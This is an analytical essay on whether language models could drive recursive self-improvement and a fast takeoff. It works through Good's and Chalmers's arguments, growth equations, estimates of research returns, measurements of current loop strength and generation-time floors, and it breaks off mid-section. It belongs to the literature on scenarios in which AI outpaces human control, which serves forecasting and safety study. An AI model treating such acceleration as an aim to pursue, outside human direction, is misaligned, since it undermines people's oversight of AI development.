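# Plausibility of recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff in language models

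## What an intelligence explosion would be, and how language models are improved

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then help develop the next ones. It might lead to an intelligence explosion, a sustained and very rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI's own work on AI. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, for most of that time without a specific machine to discuss. They can now discuss large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the companies that build these models use them to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Whether this process could lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, how long a round takes, and whether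 systems that get better at improving AI also get better at other things.

### Good's argument and its missing step

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The version that everyone quotes comes from 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in four steps:

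1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth doesn't follow directly from the third. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies part of the missing argument. Suppose humans build the first machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then build something better than the best that humans can build. Since humans built it, it can build something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

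To get from a series of ever-better machines to an explosion, Chalmers adds an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could easily be false. In Chalmers's own example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains never compound to more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would.

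Even if the proportionality thesis holds, the growth rate need not rise. Suppose every generation is 10 per cent better than its parent and takes a year to build. Capability then doubles about every seven years for as long as the process lasts, which is compound growth at a constant rate. If better machines are also harder to design, so that each generation takes longer than the one before, growth slows down. For the growth rate to rise, either the gain per generation has to grow or the generations have to get shorter, and Good's premises imply neither. Chalmers therefore treats the "speed explosion", in which faster processors speed up the design of even faster ones, as a distinct idea, since either explosion could happen without the other.

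There is also a smaller gap between what a machine could design and what people will have it design. The conclusion holds only if nothing intervenes, and Chalmers lists disaster, lack of interest and deliberate prevention among the things that might.

Good's ultraintelligent machine beats people at everything, so his definition assumes that skill at design comes with other skills. Whether it does is wide open for language models. Chalmers's argument doesn't need this assumption. He starts with a capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, where the more of it a system has, the better that system is at building systems that have still more. If people can build a system that exceeds them in this capacity, the capacity can explode. Any other capacity, such as the ability to do science, explodes only to the extent that it correlates with the first. Chalmers regards that correlation as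 a substantive question for each capacity, and warns that correlations found among humans may not hold among machines.

### Four claims that often run together

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently and often conflate it with stronger ideas. The phrase covers at least four different claims.

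The weakest form of recursive self-improvement is AI helping with AI research, which already happens. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two examples. In 2022 researchers used an AI system to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing, and developers now use models to help write the code for new models. Forethought applies the term recursive self-improvement to all such cases, including those in which humans still do almost all the work and those in which the gains soon taper off. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense is therefore little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

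The claim that AI research can be fully automated is much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues call the technical side of full automation "automatability" and define it as AI's ability to make improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could have such systems and still employ its researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

The next claim is that AI progress accelerates by itself, meaning that it keeps speeding up even while human labour, computing power and every other outside input stay fixed. This happens when a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI's algorithms raises the pace of further gains by more than 1 per cent. Full automation does not guarantee this, because a laboratory staffed entirely by AI will slow down, as a human one would, if good ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Full automation is not strictly necessary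 either. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, acceleration depends on how strongly better AI raises research output, and a fixed human staff can still be involved. However, work that only humans can do tends to weaken that effect.

Finally, someone may claim that the acceleration is fast and goes far. Acceleration could begin from such a low speed that decades pass before anyone notices much, or it could soon stop because some input becomes scarce. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, which is much stricter than the usual sense. Hardly anyone forecasts this. In its essay, Forethought doubts that any researcher in the field expects a literal infinity, and treats the infinite curve as a model that might fit for a while before progress reaches some limit.

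A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI in months or less. It can happen without self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought considers a world in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the multiplier then stays at ten. Progress follows the same curve as before, but each year brings as much of it as humans alone would have made in a decade. If humans alone would have needed five years to get from human-level AI to something far stronger, it would take six months in this world.

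The feedback loop can speed up progress only if AI helps with the research. Full automation is not strictly necessary, but without it the gain is capped. If people still have to do a tenth of the work in each research project at their old pace, and nothing else can proceed meanwhile, the project can never become more than ten times as fast, however much the other nine-tenths improves. The case for fast takeoff can rest on either a very large fixed speed-up or a loop that accelerates. Most of the theoretical literature is about the loop, because it might turn a modest initial speed-up into a large one.

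### Slow and fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days (definitions reproduced by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI). This definition of fast is very narrow for language models, since a single large training run can take longer than that, so it is more useful to count months as fast.

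In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) drew a different contrast, between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration. He defined takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent now, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change on record. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that version would already transform the world.

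Christiano and proponents of a fast takeoff disagree largely about what happens before the most powerful systems exist. Christiano expects weaker AI to have already transformed the world by then, while proponents of a fast takeoff expect the world to still look fairly normal.

One weakness of Christiano's test is that economic output can jump even when AI capability improves gradually. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where AI improves steadily for years but has no major effect on the economy until just before it becomes transformative. A feedback loop in AI research depends on AI capability rather than economic output, so the test is better for judging how much warning society would get than for judging whether the loop is accelerating.

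### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. To generate text, it selects one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

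The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, a program runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the word that follows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. A large run uses many thousands of specialised chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, say that training a system from scratch takes months.

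A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant, so developers put it through post-training. They may first train it to imitate examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model that predicts what human raters would prefer, or a program that checks whether the answer is right.

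Developers can improve what a model does without changing its weights. One way is to connect it to agent software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it run programs, search the web, edit files and keep notes. The software feeds the results back to the model so that it can try again. The same model can do far more with a good harness than in a basic chat window. It can also do more when developers let it generate a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, though this uses more computing power per question.

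All this depends on computing power, data and algorithms. Companies use computing power for the final training run, for experiments that test ideas beforehand, and for running finished models, including the ones that do research. The data consist of text and, increasingly, tasks on which models can practise. The algorithms include the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights and the recipe for mixing data. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less training compute, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. According to the estimate Cunningham and colleagues give, the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is a narrow measure, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and prediction error is not the same as usefulness, but it shows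 how much room there has been for improvement through ideas alone.

In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine a language model's capabilities. Those capabilities then help researchers find more efficient algorithms, which creates a feedback loop.

### Why a language model is not a seed AI

The early literature instead pictured a single program that improves itself. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: seed AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Seed AI* adds that it would do so without human intervention, perhaps starting from minimal intelligence and reaching the human level or beyond after many rewrites. Each round of improvement need take no longer than an edit to the program's code.

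Language models do not fit the picture well. A few hundred lines of code are enough to run a simple one. Almost everything it can do is in the weights, which neither people nor AIs can yet read and edit the way a programmer edits a program. An AI might rewrite the training code in an afternoon, but producing a better model still requires running that code on a great many chips. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which changes justify a large run, so they test candidates at small scale first and discard most of them. Sometimes a trick that worked on a small model does nothing for a large one. The new model may also need new data. Improving a language model is therefore usually more like a staff of engineers designing next year's model, with AI doing a growing part of the engineering, than like a mind editing itself.

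Some experimental systems come closer to Yudkowsky's idea. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts them by whether they modify their prompt, their memory and stored skills, their weights, or the code of their agent software. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own agent code, but it depends on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria to tell whether a rewrite was an improvement. The paper reports that self-improvement loops of this general kind tend to level off, in some cases after a few rounds, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

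This is decent evidence that today's models in a clever harness would not make a seed AI. It is weaker evidence about the improvement loop that runs through a whole company, because each cycle of that loop adds new data, experiments and training runs, and no single system has to understand itself.

### The routes and how long they take

A model can help improve models in several ways, some much faster than others. Forethought estimates that designing a better harness takes seconds, designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to EUV lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades. The other times below are rough orders of magnitude.

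| Route | What the AI does | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Rewrites the prompts, tools and control code around an unchanged model | Seconds to days |
| Code | Makes the programs for training and running models faster | Hours to weeks |
| Data | Writes, filters or grades training material and builds practice tasks | Days to months, including training on the result |
| Post-training methods | Changes the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of an existing model | Days to months |
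| Pretraining methods | Finds a better network design or training recipe for a new model | Months |
| Chip design | Designs a better chip for existing factories | One to several years |
| Chip manufacturing | Develops new machines and processes for making chips | Years to decades |

Forethought's essay gives a good reason to doubt that the quick routes in the top row could produce an explosion in an afternoon. These routes change only a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research, so they probably stop producing gains unless the slower parts improve too. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness may find some real gains, but the underlying model stays the same. At the other end, chip improvements are so slow that most arguments for a fast takeoff exclude them and cover only what software could do on existing hardware.

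*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2025) estimates how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion, assuming that AI has fully automated the research and that software progress would otherwise accelerate. In this analysis, retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it, because more efficient algorithms can also shorten training runs. If runs initially take 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would with no retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long, and more than seven months. Davidson presents these as rough figures.

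## When the feedback loop speeds itself up

Davidson's figures for retraining assume that software progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, but it might not. Better AI adds research effort, but researchers find the easy ideas first, and each later one takes more work. Most attempts to work out which effect is stronger use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

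### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

Eth and Davidson give a small example of the two effects. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which produces one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take eight months in total. Progress stays steady if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, speeds up if it takes fewer, and slows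 down if it takes more.

Jones's equation describes the same contest without the artificial steps:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much progress, because they repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

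growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the staff stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles. With any β above zero, a fixed human staff makes slower and slower proportional progress, so steady growth requires an ever larger staff. This fits the twentieth century fairly well, since the number of researchers grew exponentially while the rate of economic growth stayed roughly constant.

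If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, doubling efficiency halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, so the same chips can run twice as many. Labour is then L = C · A. Forethought puts this into Jones's equation and gets:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The proportional growth rate now varies with A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than one. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (Forethought's essay uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. That quantity also has its threshold at one, but its values are different.)

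If A starts at 1 and the rate constant, δ · C^λ, is one per year, integrating the equation gives the time for each doubling, which shows the effect of the exponent.

| Exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.65 years | 0.56 years | 0.49 years | 3.75 years |
| 1.0 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.8 | 0.74 years | 0.85 years | 0.98 years | 15 years |

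With an exponent of 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after five years. With an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent more time. The two paths are far apart after ten doublings but only about five weeks apart at the first, so someone in a laboratory with noisy measurements would have trouble telling which path they were on until fairly late.

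The value of r shows whether progress accelerates but not how strongly. An exponent of 1.2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.8, where r is 1.25, or from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, where r is 2, and both pairs give the same curve. Efficiency can also improve a lot when r is below one. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and full automation has already cut the first doubling to a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

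In this model, A stands only for efficiency, so better software produces more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. Forethought calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. This seems right if the copies can do all the research, but if they lack an ability the research needs, more copies won't supply it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

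### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate r, because human research should reveal it too. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, Jones's equation requires that β times the growth rate of efficiency equal λ times the growth rate of research effort. It follows that r equals the first growth rate divided by the second. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer whether an explosion would happen: see whether algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI.)

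For the US economy as a whole, the feedback loop clearly would not speed itself up. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. For software, r looks higher. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for several kinds of software, using a statistical version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation in progress.

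| Field and period | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Number of researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish chess engine, 2013–2024 | Test games run to try out changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
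| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90 per cent intervals. Most of the central estimates for software are above one, but the rows vary widely in quality. Chess has by far the best software data, with 255 measurements of the engine's strength and a daily record of tests. It is also the only software field in the table with an estimate below one. The fitted values, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, imply that if a chess engine could do its own research, each doubling of its efficiency would take about 6 per cent longer than the last.

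Each of the other four software estimates rests on a single data point, the average rate of improvement over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions, under which r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 37. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Its two-year doubling time comes from a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

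The chess data also show that the simple ratio of growth rates can be far too high as an estimate of r. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the ratio gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fuller estimate. Computer vision and reinforcement learning have too few data to do much better than the simple ratio, and their central estimates are very close to it. If the ratio is too high by a similar factor in those fields, the true values are well below one.

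A more basic problem is how to measure research effort. A narrow count, such as the people working on the leading systems, often grows much faster than a broad count of everyone in the field, and so gives a lower r. Researchers also move into fields that look promising, so rapid progress may attract effort as well as result from it. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

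Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for language models also fall on either side of one, depending on which of two reasonable measures of research effort they use. Counting published papers gives a central estimate above one, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. The other measure uses OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, their formula gives an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI benefited from. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

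Eth and Davidson adjust figures like these to reach a best guess. They raise r by perhaps a factor of two because training improvements multiply with better post-training and with methods that make finished models run faster. They think it could be up to twice as high again because efficiency measures miss new capabilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers kept getting more computing power for experiments, and an AI workforce on fixed hardware would not. The direction of each adjustment makes sense, but the sizes are guesses, and any one of them could move r across the threshold.

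The equation may also fail under these conditions. Jones wrote it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, while an explosion would multiply the number of AI researchers many times within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

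My reading of all this would be too strong if it put r firmly on either side.

The evidence supports an r near one for AI software. This is so close to the threshold that modest help from outside the software loop could determine whether the loop speeds itself up.

### Several loops at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop helped by other fields of research and by the economy. Its model has several research sectors, each of which can make the others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more automated software researchers.

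Suppose there are two sectors, and a 1 per cent improvement in either one raises its own speed of improvement by 0.7 per cent and the other's by 0.35 per cent. Each sector would slow down on its own, because 0.7 is less than one. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each sector's speed rises by 1.05 per cent, so both accelerate. With more sectors, the percentages form a table, or matrix, and improvement accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one. This eigenvalue measures how much the whole network amplifies an improvement that keeps passing through it.

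The economic loop is similar. More capable AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" can mean either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. The company loop is already running. Revenues at AI companies are roughly tripling each year, though investors still provide most of the money. The national loop looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

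Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. The 5 per cent is strikingly small, but full automation of software research is a very large assumption. The result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, but this too is a condition the model can't establish.

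Connections between sectors can also hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, one that AI can improve and one that it can't. If each uses half the computing power, cutting the first one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls because AI can't improve the second process.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are judgements, but their ranking has some historical support. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r of around 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, well above any of their estimates for AI software. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the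 slowest, which weakens the case for fast takeoff.

### How strong the loop is now

All these models ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the software loop while people still do much of the work. They use elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the others held fixed. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if:

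return to research × elasticity of research effort to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

In the simple model of full automation, 1 per cent more efficiency means 1 per cent more AI researchers, so the two elasticities multiply to one and whether the feedback loop speeds up depends only on r. When AI does part of the work, the product of the elasticities is probably smaller, so r has to be correspondingly larger for the loop to speed up.

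Cunningham and colleagues use a value of one for the return to research. They take an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale for comparing models across many benchmarks. A regression of ECI scores on training compute gives an elasticity of about 6.5 when capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI. One ECI point therefore corresponds to roughly 17 per cent more training compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so a point also corresponds to about 17 per cent more algorithmic efficiency.

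They have almost no direct evidence for the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the feedback loop to speed itself up. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 per cent.

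For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but by the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent.

Over the whole period, the gain of 16 ECI points corresponds to a nearly twelvefold increase in algorithmic efficiency. With a return to research of one, research productivity would also have had to rise nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold for acceleration, but it rose fourfold at most. Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of 0.56, but acceleration requires more than 1.

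### How far the verdict depends on its inputs

The loop strength is simple to recalculate under other assumptions. In each row below, everything not mentioned stays as Cunningham and colleagues have it.

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Original: fourfold productivity gain, efficiency triples each year | 0.56 |
| Productivity gain of 1.4-fold | 0.14 |
| Productivity gain of twofold | 0.28 |
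| Productivity gain of eightfold | 0.84 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 0.64 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, productivity gain of twofold | 0.59 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would strengthen their conclusion. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also covers only how much more staff get done, and research needs computing power for experiments as well as staff time. Even an eightfold gain, roughly the rise in Anthropic's daily output of merged code per engineer since 2024, would leave the loop below the threshold.

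The assumed growth rates matter more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small-scale pretraining to a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole process of making a model. At tenfold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 or 8 per cent per ECI point, so the estimated 9 per cent is enough for acceleration.

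However, that calculation combines a recent estimate of progress with older growth rates for research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If research effort grows more than about 3.7-fold a year, the loop falls below the threshold again, even with efficiency growing tenfold. The ratio of growth rates is also valid only when progress is steady, which it may no longer be.

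The size of an ECI point does not affect the product of the three terms. Capability appears in two of them, as the result of better algorithms and as a cause of more research, so its units cancel. If every ECI point were twice as large, each would bring twice the gain in productivity but also require twice the gain in efficiency.

The assumption that better algorithms work just like more training compute doesn't cancel out. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme version, new algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run, and capability stops rising unless computing power grows too. A more hopeful explanation they offer is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because runs kept getting larger, and would look for different ones if hardware were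 fixed.

Averaging over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose research productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The total gain would still be fourfold and the average still 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four points would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published data that would rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. Their figure is therefore better evidence that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and Opus 4.8 than that it was still too weak at the end of that period.

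## How fast and how far an explosion could go

A feedback loop that speeds itself up can still be slow or stop early. How fast progress eventually gets depends mostly on how short each cycle can become, and how far it goes depends on the limits to improvement.

### Accelerating for ever without reaching infinity

In Jones's equation with AI as the researcher, any exponent above one takes efficiency to infinity by a definite date. This happens because the equation makes the speed of improvement a fixed power of the current level. Forethought gives a counterexample that needs only a small change:

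dA/dt = A log A

The proportional growth rate is now log A, which rises as A rises, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. Suppose A starts at 2 and time is in years. A then squares about every 0.69 years, going from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. It passes 27 quadrillion after four years but stays finite at every later date. If instead dA/dt = A², with the same start, the first doubling takes three months, the next six weeks and the next three weeks, and A reaches infinity after six months.

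The general test is whether the times taken by each further bit of improvement add up to a finite total, however far improvement goes. If they do, the curve reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Otherwise, it never reaches infinity.

Research could in principle follow the A log A pattern. Forethought's example is a population of AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number. But the pattern would break if the researchers duplicated a little effort or if ideas got slightly harder to find. If improvement were continuous, this kind of growth would have little practical importance.

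### What changes when each round takes time

Improvement comes in steps, because a better model can't help with research until someone has built it. The generation time is the time from one improved system to the next. If it stays fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the gains are, because only finitely many steps fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

Generation times can shrink, though, and Forethought proves a theorem for that case. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

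1. The generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from those rounds add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the second fails, capability stays below some fixed level forever. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish within the finite total time, and their combined gains exceed every finite level.

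Rounds of self-improvement can keep getting shorter and still take an infinite amount of time in total. If they take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, although the first million rounds take only about 14 years. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at just over 100 years.

Forethought uses these two sequences to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first process, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 raised to its current level. If capability starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or a little over two years, but there is no singularity. In the second process, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability does reach infinity after about a century, but it is still only about 460 a year before then, so the first process would seem more like an explosion to anyone who lived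 through both.

So we can't infer much about how fast a takeoff would be from whether a singularity is possible. The theorem is more useful for showing how much depends on generation time.

### Solomonoff's four years, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early model in which each generation takes less time than the one before. In Forethought's simplified version, AI does all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite.

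The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years and that people spend a steady sum on artificial computer scientists. These scientists make the cost fall faster, which makes the next ones cheaper. If the yearly budget would initially buy as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community, the equations reach infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.5. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that such results usually mean the equations no longer hold. He predicted instead that the community would become at least 100 times as productive within about 11 years.

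The simplified version changes a great deal if no generation can take less than a month.

| Doubling | Time it takes, no floor | Finished after | Time it takes, one-month floor | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 1.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6th | 3 weeks | 47.3 months | 1 month | 47.5 months |
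| 10th | 34 hours | just under 48 months | 1 month | 51.5 months |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 48 months | 1 month | 61.5 months |

The one-month floor makes no difference for the first five doublings. After four years, when the original sequence reaches infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Growth is exponential from then on, with speed doubling every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. With a six-month floor, speed would eventually grow only fourfold a year, so the height of the floor matters far more than whether the sequence would have reached infinity without it.

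Growth eventually becomes exponential here because each round multiplies speed by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear, and if the factor kept rising, growth could keep accelerating despite the floor on generation time. Forethought finds a constant factor quite plausible and thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. It therefore sketches an explosion that begins at the human pace of progress, accelerates while AI shortens each round, continues for a while at a constant machine pace, and levels off.

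### What sets the generation time today

Developing a new generation of language models takes research to find improvements, a pretraining run, reinforcement learning and other post-training, and testing before people rely on the models. In a March 2025 analysis of retraining, Davidson estimated that a leading training run took about three months and that frontier models came one to two years apart. Most of the time between generations therefore went to something other than the final training run.

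Companies now release models much more often, which is only weak evidence that model generations are getting shorter. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do AI model releases keep coming?"), found that Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days from July up to September. OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. Many of these releases were cheaper or repackaged versions of earlier models, and the gap between wholly new flagships hardly changed at either company. Release dates also depend on competitors and investors, and a company can use a model in its own research before selling it.

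AI can shorten some parts of the cycle more easily than others:

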